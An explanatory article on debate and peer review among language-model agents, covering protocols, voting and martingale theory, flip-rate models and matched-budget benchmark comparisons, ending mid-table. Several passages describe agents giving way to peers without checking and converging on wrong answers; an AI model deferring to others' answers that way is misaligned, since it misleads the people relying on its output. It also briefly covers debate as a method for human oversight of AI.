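# Debate and peer review among language-model agents: effects on output quality and difficulty of audit

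## What debate and peer review among agents are

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds, after which the system returns one result. In agent peer review, one agent produces a piece of work, such as a change to a program, and other agents criticise it before the system accepts it. Developers have tried these procedures on mathematics problems, medical questions, phishing emails, code review and grading other models' output. Both use several times the computation of a single answer, and both leave a long record of messages in which it can be hard to find where a conclusion came from. This raises the questions of whether the extra rounds improve the result more than a simpler use of the same computation would, and whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards how the agents reached it.

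### Agents, calls, tokens and temperature

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short string, often a word or part of a word. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model call is one complete request, in which the software sends the model a prompt and gets back a reply. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the software includes it in the next prompt, so the software runs a debate between models by copying one call's output into another call's prompt.

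The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. This is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the chance of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model has only two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$, the probabilities become about 94% and 6% at $T = 0.5$, and about 67% and 33% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, three copies of one model can give three different answers to the same prompt.

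An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and that acts over one or more steps. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, adds planning and memory to the definition. In the simplest debates, though, an agent is little more than a separate conversation with the same model.

### A debate with three agents and three rounds

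*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in May 2023, describes the best-known protocol. One of its example questions is the sum 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, which equals 160. In round 1, three agents answered separately and gave the wrong answers 236, −214 and 210. In round 2, the software pasted the other two agents' replies, including their working, into each agent's conversation and added a request: "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" All three agents answered 160. In round 3, the software repeated this step with the new replies. No agent changed its answer, and the final vote was unanimous.

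Another sum from the same paper ended without full agreement. The agents were asked for 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which is −293, and first answered 378, −351 and −357. After one exchange, two of them gave −293 and the other gave 19. The rule that turns such a split into a single output is called the decision rule. Du and colleagues took the majority answer, −293.

The copied replies contain arguments as well as numbers. In a word problem about a treasure chest, one agent began with a muddled equation and the answer 225, changed its answer to 560 after reading its peer's correct working, and in round 3 wrote that it agreed with the peer's 595. It is unclear from its message whether it had checked the arithmetic or simply given way. Most of these debates end in agreement. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the consensus rate was 88.6%. Du and colleagues called the agents relatively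 "agreeable" and suspected that this came from training on human feedback. In some of the debates they print, the agents converged on a wrong answer.

### A producer, a reviewer and a critic on one code change

Peer review divides the work differently from debate. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a small system with three roles. A main agent writes code, a reviewer writes a review of it, and a critic checks whether each fault the reviewer reported is real and whether the reviewer missed any. While the reviewer and critic exchange messages, only the review changes, not the code. Once they agree, or after five exchanges, the main agent edits the code and a new review begins. If they agree at once that the code has no faults, the system accepts it unchanged.

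One of their cases is a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user can hide the duplicate tick labels on charts that share an axis, but clearing a chart brought the hidden labels back because the clearing function wiped the tick settings. In its first review, the reviewer made the tempting mistake of letting the function wipe the settings and restoring them afterwards. The critic objected, the two agents quickly agreed, and the main agent removed the over-broad reset in a patch of about 20 lines that passed the hidden tests. Without reviewers, the same coding agent wrote 45 lines that restored the settings after they were wiped, and its patch failed. Qiu and Gill chose this case to show the mechanism at its best. They also print a case in which the loop led the main agent to make a needless change that broke the patch.

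The peer review here differs from the debate in the arithmetic example because neither the reviewer nor the critic solved the task. The distinction is not always clear, though. For debate, Motger and colleagues require a discussion in which agents can oppose one another over multiple rounds. A reviewer and critic who answer each other therefore come close to debate, while a lone reviewer whose comments get no reply does not qualify.

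### The design choices

Designing a debate system involves roughly a dozen separate decisions, and two systems with the same name may share few of them. Motger and colleagues tallied the main decisions behind 151 designs from papers they had gathered by July 2025.

| Choice | Most common form | Other forms |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees whom | Every agent reads every other agent (72.2%) | Chains, rings, stars, trees and other structured networks (23.2%); separate groups (3.3%) |
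| Models | The same model for all agents (81.5%) | Different models in one debate (27.8%) |
| Roles besides debater | Judge (38.4%) | Summariser (21.9%); discussion leader (17.2%); verifier (6.0%) |
| Who decides | The agents together (52.3%) | A judge (39.1%); a mixture of the two (4.0%) |
| Decision rule | Majority vote (46.4%) | Consensus (20.6%); a judge's weighing of the arguments (13.4%); scoring (10.3%) |

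Some designs fall under more than one heading, so a row can add up to more than 100%. The decision-rule percentages cover only the 97 designs that formalise one. More than a third of the designs have no formal rule for getting from the last messages to the output, which makes them harder to check.

Full visibility lets a good argument reach every agent, but it requires a lot of copying. With $n$ agents and $R$ rounds, the software copies $n(n-1)(R-1)$ replies between agents. Over three rounds, that is 12 replies for three agents and 180 for ten. Sparser networks require less copying, and Motger and colleagues report that some of them match the accuracy of full visibility. The agents reply simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs and take turns in 42.4%. When they take turns, the early speakers can anchor the later ones.

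The agents in a debate can be copies of one model or different models. Copies share their training and so, presumably, many of their mistakes. Mixing models adds variety but makes it hard to tell whether a good result came from the debate or from the strongest model. Assigning roles is a simpler way to add variety. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, though on only a hundred questions.

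*Debate-based Cooperation*, a design-pattern page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives two options for when to stop a debate: after a preset number of rounds, or when the agents reach consensus. A fixed number of rounds makes the amount of computation predictable. An open-ended debate can finish early on easy questions, but it ends when the agents agree, even if they have found no reason to agree.

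### Two purposes under one name

"Debate" also refers to an older proposal with a different aim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards an agent only for winning. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

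"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the narrow point where the argument stops, without surveying every destination. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose under the rules, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

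That rule shows how different the two ideas are. Du and colleagues prompt agents to abandon their answers for better ones, but an agent that does so in the game of Irving and colleagues has conceded. Du and colleagues' 2023 protocol is meant to improve a joint answer when the system runs. Irving and colleagues' 2018 game is a training method meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger agents, which can answer without debating after training. Experiments with weaker judges have had mixed results. Many of the designs in the table also contain a judge, but it is normally another language model that serves as the decision rule, and researchers measure success by the accuracy of the output.

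### What its proponents hoped for

Du and colleagues drew on Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the product of many interacting parts. They expected separate agents to pursue several lines of reasoning at once and to catch one another's errors, even when every agent started out wrong. One of their tests suggests that seeing peers' reasoning improves accuracy. Agents scored 71.1% on MMLU when they saw their peers' reasoning as well as their final answers, compared with 63.0%, no better than a single agent, when they saw only the answers.

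*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on scientific peer review. Each agent solves the problem alone, reviews every peer's solution step by step, attaches a confidence score from 1 to 10 to each review, and then revises its own answer using the reviews it receives. A majority vote decides the final answer. Xu, Shi and colleagues were responding to a known weakness of self-checking. On a test about the colours of objects, asking a model to correct itself cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 28.3%, whereas peer review raised it to 73.2%. The analogy with science is loose, because a journal's referees have studied in different places and read different things, while copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

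CSIRO adds a hope that concerns audit: because the agents write out their arguments and evidence, the procedure should stay transparent and explainable.

The gains reported in 2023 looked large. Using three agents running GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and two rounds of debate, Du and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.3% to 83.2% and beat every method they compared against on all ten of their datasets. These figures are for models that have long since been replaced and for school-level problems that current models rarely get wrong.

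### Self-consistency and matched budgets

A comparison with a single answer cannot show that the exchange of arguments produced these gains. Three agents over two rounds generate six answers, and six attempts would probably beat one even if the agents never communicated. The natural rival is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced before debate became popular. The software samples $m$ independent answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to the same question and returns the most common one:

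$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Majority voting samples several answers to the same question and picks the most common one, on the theory that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples at a temperature of 0.7, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Software must be able to compare and count the answers, so the method suits arithmetic better than biographies or code reviews.

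A matched-budget comparison lets both methods use the same amount of a stated resource. Du and colleagues included one between a vote over six independent answers and a debate among three agents over two rounds. The vote scored 81.0% on GSM8K, so voting alone achieved half of debate's eight-point lead over a single answer. The other four points are uncertain because each score comes from a hundred problems and has a standard error of nearly four points. Debate did beat voting on every test where they could hold a vote, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation, and ten agents debating for two rounds scored 89.0%, against 85.0% for a vote over 50 answers. However, Xu and colleagues found that plain voting and the same debate protocol performed about equally on GSM8K, at 81.8% and 81.6%, and researchers who later ran matched-budget experiments attributed most of debate's gains to the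 vote.

How debate compares with voting depends heavily on which resource a study holds equal. The six-answer comparison equalised the number of answers, but the number of generated tokens still differed. On GSM8K, the vote generated about 660 tokens per question and the debate about 524, while on MMLU the debate generated more, at 528 against 422. These counts exclude the tokens the agents read, and debaters have to read their peers' replies in every round after the first. The debate method also takes fewer calls than the form of peer review used by Xu and colleagues, in which three agents need twelve calls for a single cycle: three solutions, six reviews and three revisions.

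### The execution graph

An execution graph records a run as steps joined by links that show which output fed which step. The graph of the three-round debate about 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 can be drawn with the question on the left, then three columns of three boxes, one box for each model call, and a box for the vote on the right. Three arrows run from the question to the first column. Each box in the second column receives three arrows, one from the same agent's earlier reply and two from its peers' replies, so nine arrows connect the first two columns. Nine more connect the second column to the third, and three run from the third column to the vote. The graph has nine calls and 24 arrows in total, counting only the newest reply from each agent.

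Self-consistency with nine answers also takes nine calls, but its graph has 18 arrows, and each answer has only one route to the vote. In the debate, each first-round answer has nine routes, and a mistake can pass along any of them and may be corrected or reworded on the way. An auditor who distrusts one answer in a plain vote can remove it and recount. To remove a first-round answer from a debate, the auditor would need to know what the six later calls would have produced without it, and the stored messages do not contain that.

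The graphs in the survey by Motger and colleagues instead show which agents may send messages to which. The communication graph for this debate has three points and six arrows, however many rounds there are. An execution graph grows with every call, and in many systems nobody can draw it in advance. For example, Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic may agree at once or go back and forth five times, depending on the sampled replies, so two runs on the same code can produce execution graphs of different shapes.

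## What theory says about when exchanging arguments can help

In Du and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, a plain vote improved on a single answer about half as much as debate did. Mathematical models help explain how a vote can produce such an improvement without discussion, and what discussion would have to add to do better.

### Voting without discussion

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

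$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5=0.683$$

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. With 25 such agents, the vote is right about 85% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five is right 31.7% of the time, and every further pair of voters lowers that figure.

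Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version for questions with more than two possible answers. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $K$ the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is at least

$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}$$

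The theorem assumes that the agents answer independently, that they all have the same probability of giving each answer, and that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. The right answer's probability can be below one half. For example, if each agent has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving each of two wrong ones, a large enough group will almost always choose correctly.

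The requirement that the group be "large enough" matters because the guarantee is very loose. For the 40-30-30 question, it applies only with more than 300 agents, and with 1,200 it guarantees only a 63% chance that the vote is right, when the true chance is close to 100%. Choi and colleagues also give a simpler bound, $1-\exp(-2N(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2)$, for agents whose chance $p$ of being right exceeds one half. For the five voters above, it guarantees 9.5%, while the actual chance is 68.3%. The theorem therefore shows which way voting moves accuracy as the group grows, but is little help in estimating how much five agents will gain.

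Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard correction. If any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ votes are equivalent to only $n/(1+\rho(n-1))$ independent votes. At $\rho = 0.5$, five votes are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and the total stays below two however many agents vote.

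### Debate as a count of answers

Choi and colleagues then add discussion. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the first is right, an agent might have weights (2, 1).

To answer, the agent first draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that add up to one, here centred on the proportions 2 to 1. It then draws its answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the model's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness of sampling. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight, so this agent is right with probability 2/3.

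After everyone has answered, each agent reads the answers and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that chose it. When every agent reads every other, each agent also counts its own last answer. Each agent then answers again from the new weights.

Suppose the agent reads three answers, each right with probability 2/3. Four things can happen.

| Right answers among the three | Chance | New weights | New belief in the right answer |
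|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |

The agent's belief may rise to 5/6 or fall to 1/3, but the average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 2/3, where the agent began. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers the agent reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition in every round.

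They conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work". The theorem covers only one agent's belief, though, and a debate usually ends in a vote. In the example, a round of debate makes that vote slightly less accurate. Before any discussion, a vote among three agents who are each right with probability 2/3 is right 74.1% of the time. After one round, all three share one of the beliefs in the table, and a vote over their new answers is right 72.4% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but because they have all read the same three answers, their errors coincide more often and the vote corrects fewer of them.

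The result also doesn't cover every network. Some break its condition, and belief in the right answer is then no longer a martingale and can fall in expectation. Suppose three agents are in a line, so that the middle one reads both ends and the ends read only the middle. All start with weights (1, 1), and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After the update, the agents' beliefs in the right answer, starting from that end, are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's 40% is now above its neighbourhood's average of 38.3%, so its expected belief in the next round drops to 39.4%.

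Choi and colleagues show that even when agents start with different beliefs, the group's pooled belief stays constant in expectation, as long as every agent reads every other agent and all have the same total weight. If one agent knows much more than the others, the others gain on average what the expert loses.

### What a count leaves out

The counting rule adds one for each answer, whether it is a guess or comes with a complete proof, but real debaters also read each other's working. In Du and colleagues' first arithmetic example, three agents that had all started out wrong agreed on the right answer after one exchange. Under the counting rule, reading three wrong answers could only have lowered their belief in the right one. The agents either found something useful in the working or calculated better the second time, and the theoretical model includes neither possibility.

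Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open-ended tasks by measuring how similar the replies are instead of counting identical ones. The model could then handle essays and summaries, but it would still give more weight to common reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

Agents in this model also become harder to sway over time. In the example, the total weight grows by three each round, from 3 to 33 in ten rounds, so a late message has little effect. A language model keeps no such total between calls, and one striking message at the end may change its answer. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only agents that all reply at once, and that agents that take turns may behave differently.

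A martingale could still describe real debates fairly well if good and bad arguments persuaded agents about equally often. In Choi and colleagues' own experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat on most tests. This fits the counting model, but it would also fit any other process in which corrections and new mistakes cancel out.

### Messages between agents with the same evidence

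A different argument allows messages to contain anything at all. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, asks what a transcript could add for agents that already hold the same evidence. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_0$ the evidence that every agent receives, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the evidence that only one agent each receives, and $H$ the full transcript of the debate. The quantity $I(A;B \mid C)$, called conditional mutual information, measures how much learning $B$ would reduce the uncertainty about $A$ for someone who already knows $C$. The proposition is:

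$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_0)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y;H \mid X_0)=0$$

If the agents' private evidence contains no further information about the answer, neither does the transcript, whatever the rules of the debate. The agents produce the transcript from their evidence and from random draws that are independent of the answer, and processing evidence cannot add information about the answer. For example, five analysts with identical copies of a file can't learn anything from one another that the file doesn't contain.

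The proposition concerns an ideal reader, who extracts everything the evidence implies. Such a reader would know the answer to Du and colleagues' sum at once, while the agents in the debate needed a second attempt. Extra computing can help a limited reasoner even without new information. Debate, longer reasoning and voting over more samples are all ways to use that computing. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the proposition doesn't show which works best for the same amount of computing, so experiments are needed to compare them.

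In the proposition, evidence means the material that the agents receive for the task. But two models with different training may know different facts, and if those facts count as private evidence, the condition fails even when both models read the same prompt. The result is therefore strongest for copies of one model, which make up most of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey.

When agents do hold different evidence, it may be useful only when combined. Suppose three agents each privately see one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. A debate between two of them would still leave them with a 50% chance of being right, while all three together have enough information to know the answer. Even when every agent takes part, debate helps only if they mention what they know, pass it on accurately and combine it correctly.

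Reading peers' replies also leaves an agent less room to reason. In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, each agent has one fixed allowance of tokens for reading and reasoning. Say the allowance is 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each peer's reply takes 500. A debater in a group of five reads four replies and has 1,800 tokens left for its own reasoning, while a voter that reads none has 3,800. Reading the replies does the debater no harm if a solution takes 1,000 tokens, but keeps it from finishing one that takes 2,500. In this theory, communication helps only when what the agents learn from each other is worth more than the reasoning they give up. Reading does less harm as the allowance grows.

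### Corrective and harmful flips

None of this explains why the same debate procedure might help on one set of questions and hurt on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple account based on how often agents change their answers. A corrective flip is a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and a harmful flip is a change from the right answer to a wrong one. Let $t$ be the chance that a wrong agent makes a corrective flip in a round, and $h$ the chance that a right agent makes a harmful one. If a share $p$ of agents is right before the round, the expected change in that share is

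$$(1-p)\,t-p\,h$$

The change is negative whenever

$$p>\frac{t}{t+h}$$

With $t = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points from corrective flips and loses 6 to harmful ones, a net gain of 6 points. A group that starts at 85% gains 4.5 and loses 8.5, a net loss of 4. The agents recognise errors equally well in both groups, but the stronger group has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

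At these rates, each round closes 40% of a group's remaining distance to the threshold. The weaker group rises from 60% to 66% and then 69.6%, while the stronger falls from 85% to 81% and then 78.6%. After enough rounds, any group would be close to the threshold, whatever its initial ability.

That last prediction depends heavily on the assumption that $t$ and $h$ are constant, which makes a right agent as likely to give way when every peer agrees with it as when every peer disagrees. Suppose instead that each agent copies a randomly chosen peer with probability $s$. A wrong agent then becomes right with probability $sp$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $s(1-p)$. The gains and losses are both $sp(1-p)$, so they cancel at every level of accuracy, and accuracy under pure copying is again a martingale.

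If right answers persuade with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, the expected change becomes $p(1-p)(a-b)$, which has no threshold. Whatever the starting accuracy, debate helps if right answers are more persuasive and hurts if wrong ones are. Real agents probably fall between fixed flip rates and proportional copying, so a threshold estimated on one set of questions may not apply to another.

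Raising the agents' average accuracy is also not enough for debate to beat a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If one round of debate lifts each agent to 66% but leaves them all agreeing, the system is right 66% of the time, about two points less than the vote without debate. If the agents somehow stayed independent at 66%, their vote would be right 78% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves more generally that the more correlated the debaters' answers are, the more accurate each debater must be for debate to beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

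### Giving right answers more influence

Most of the replies to Choi and colleagues keep their account of debate but change how much each agent counts. Choi and colleagues tried this first. In one version, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, so no agent switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy rose well above the vote's, but the software must be given the right answer in advance. They also tested two practical versions. In one, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate with the model they tested, but neither beat the plain vote on average, as might be expected, since both use the majority's answer as a substitute for the right one.

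*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents weight each answer by a confidence score, and confidence correlates with correctness, the belief becomes a submartingale, meaning that its expected value can rise but not fall. The only assumption that changes is that every answer counts equally. In the example with weights (2, 1), if a right answer adds 1.5 to its weight and a wrong one adds 0.5, the expected belief after one round rises from 66.7% to 75.7%. If the agents are instead more confident when they are wrong, so that a right answer adds 0.5 and a wrong one 1.5, it falls to 56.8%. The paper treats diversity among the agents separately, as something that raises the chance of starting with the right answer but does not change the later dynamics.

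Confidence is least useful when most agents are confident in the same mistake. In *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find any agent that doesn't share the mistake by asking each one to predict what the others believe. They reason that an agent that sees through a common misconception also expects others to fall for it, while the rest assume that everyone agrees with them. The software scores each prediction by its distance from the peers' actual average belief, then multiplies the agent's influence by $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the score and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

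Suppose four agents are 90% sure of a wrong answer and one is 90% sure of the right one. The lone agent predicts its peers perfectly and scores 1. Each of the other four predicts 90% support for the wrong answer, but the actual support among its peers is 70%, so it scores 0.92. With $\eta = 1$ and fixed beliefs, this gap is so small that the lone agent needs nine rounds to outweigh the other four combined, even though the final decision squares the weights. A larger $\eta$ would reduce the number of rounds.

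The proof that belief in the truth rises assumes that the agent with the right answer predicts the majority's error. But the score measures only how well an agent predicts the other agents' answers. A mistaken agent that correctly predicts that most others will disagree with it scores just as well, and the same rule would give that agent more influence on a question that most agents get right. Liu and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this problem because they used only questions on which a single agent consistently failed. The researchers also set up the groups to fit the theory, with a majority set to give the model's most likely answers and a minority told to think critically and sampled more randomly.

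Within those limits, the gains were large. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, the method averaged 43.3% accuracy across the six question sets, against 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. (The paper prints an average of 49.9%, which doesn't match its six figures.) But with Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, accuracy fell from 62.7% after two rounds to 53.0% after five, about the same as a single agent's 52.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that dissenters eventually give in to the persistent majority. If so, agents with the right answer give it up, although the theory requires them to keep it.

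The same paper found that ordinary debate beat voting on these hard questions, by 22.1% to 14.0%, and presents this as evidence against the view that debate adds nothing. The flip model explains the result more simply. When accuracy is that low, there are few right answers to lose, so almost any rate of corrective flips will produce a gain. Correlated errors can't be why the martingale fails either, because correlation between peers' errors makes voting less reliable but doesn't change the expected number of right answers.

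*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) changes which agents read others' messages, and when. In its system, LASE, a leader first answers alone, and the system checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. If the probability is high enough, the system stops. Otherwise one agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If doubt remains, another agent offers support and the leader revises again. Only the leader reads other agents' messages, so the condition that the martingale result depends on need not hold.

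As the example of three agents in a line showed, losing that condition isn't enough to bring improvement. Yoa and colleagues derive a gain by adding three assumptions about questions on which the leader is uncertain. They assume that a consulted agent supplies a correct lead with probability at least $\rho$ (here not a correlation), that seeing this lead raises the leader's accuracy by at least $\delta$, and that consultation does no harm on average when no correct lead appears. The gain over the leader alone is then at least the share of uncertain questions times $\rho\delta$. If the leader is unsure of 30% of questions, gets a correct lead on half of them and improves by 20 points when it does, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion mostly restates the assumptions that correct messages help and the others do no net harm.

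The LASE measurements give some support for using confidence to decide when agents should debate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. About one in seven of the confident answers was still wrong, and LASE would never send those to a second agent. On three mathematics tests with two models, LASE matched or beat a vote over seven answers while using at most about a quarter of the tokens, and much of that saving came from skipping debate.

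### Treating arguments as evidence

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, change the counting rule itself and reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. In their model, each question has several possible interpretations, which they call latent concepts, and only one is right. An agent reads the others' replies and asks how likely each reply would be under each interpretation. Its belief in interpretation $\theta$ is proportional to

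$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

where $x$ is the question and $z_j$ is agent $j$'s reply. A reply can now count for more or less, depending on how strongly it points to one interpretation.

Suppose an agent has read the question and considers two interpretations equally likely. One reply fits the right interpretation twice as well as the wrong one, and two other replies fit the wrong one twice as well. The odds for the right interpretation become 2 × ½ × ½, or ½, and the agent's belief in it drops from 50% to 33%. If the lone reply fits the right interpretation ten times as well, as a clear proof might, the odds become 2.5 and belief rises to 71%. A single strong argument can therefore outweigh a majority, which cannot happen in a vote where every answer counts equally.

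Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote if at least one first reply points to the right interpretation and several other assumptions hold. Their supporting theorem shows only that agents do better after a round whose replies include a correct lead than after a round whose replies include none. It does not show that accuracy rises from one round to the next. The example above also had a correct lead, but the agent moved away from it because there was one weak argument for it and two equally weak arguments against it.

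The most troublesome assumption is that replies are independent once the interpretation is fixed. This may be reasonable in the first round, when the agents answer alone. By the second round they have read one another's replies, and an agent that treats five copies of one argument as five independent pieces of evidence will become far too sure of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate the assumption.

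Their experiments suggest that debate can help but isn't guaranteed to. Seven-agent debate scored higher than a seven-agent vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one, though the differences were often smaller than the margin of error. Debate's largest loss was nearly eight points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning questions. On one test of judging other models' answers, most groups had become either all right or all wrong by the second round, so interaction sometimes amplified mistakes.

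Yoa and colleagues argue that the theories of Hu and Choi are compatible because they describe different situations, and mathematically this is right. Debate should improve on a vote if true arguments are usually more persuasive than false ones, but not if an argument's persuasiveness is unrelated to its truth. Neither theory shows which condition holds for a particular model on a particular task.

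### Where a gain should appear

In theory, discussion should help if the agents hold different evidence and manage to share it, if they have an outside check on proposed changes, or if the more influential messages are more often correct.

An outside check has the most predictable effect. If a test program accepts 90% of corrective changes and only 10% of harmful ones, the earlier flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold above which debate does damage rises from 75% to 96%. The group that started at 85% and lost 4 points in a round now gains 3.2. A less accurate program could still help, since by the condition that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives, this group gains as long as the program accepts fewer than about 48% of the harmful changes. But a fair comparison would give the same program to the independent agents, which could also use it to discard bad answers.

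Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also lists combining models whose errors are less correlated. That should help, but it would also improve a plain vote among the same models, so it is a better reason to use varied models than to have them exchange arguments.

In code review, agents can have different evidence, if they inspect different files, and can check their claims by running tests. In the usual benchmark debate, every agent is a copy of one model, reads the same question and has no way to test its answer. Such a debate can beat a vote only if right answers persuade agents more easily than wrong ones do, and by enough to make up for the independence agents lose when they read each other's work.

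## Benchmark experiments at matched budgets

Experiments can test whether right answers persuade agents more easily than wrong ones, provided that debate and the methods it is compared with get the same resources. In most such experiments, debate does better than a single answer but not better than a vote over independent answers. In a few, exchanging text does better than voting, partly because the researchers count resource use differently.

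### Counting the cost of a debate

Three agents who debate for three rounds write nine answers, so the simplest rival is a vote over nine independent samples. But debaters also read each other's answers, and a voter reads only the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate. Let $r$ be the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads only its peers' latest replies, the debate costs as much as

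$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

samples. The first term counts the calls and the second the copied replies. Three agents over three rounds make nine calls and read 12 copied replies. If the model writes half of each sample's tokens, a copied reply costs half a sample, and the debate costs 9 + 12 × ½ = 15 samples. Five agents over three rounds cost 35 samples, although they write only 15 answers.

Many systems also keep the earlier rounds in every prompt. The cost is then $KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2T(T-1)r$, or 22.5 samples for the three-agent debate.

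Even when token budgets don't match exactly, a comparison can show that a debate gained nothing over voting at its budget, provided the vote used fewer tokens and was at least as accurate. If the debate was more accurate but used more tokens, the result is inconclusive, because the vote might have caught up with more samples.

### Three agents against nine samples

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models because debate can hardly improve a frontier model that already answers nearly everything correctly. They made more than 5,500 runs, most with 100 questions each. Three agents debated for three rounds under Du and colleagues' protocol, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

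| Task | One agent | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

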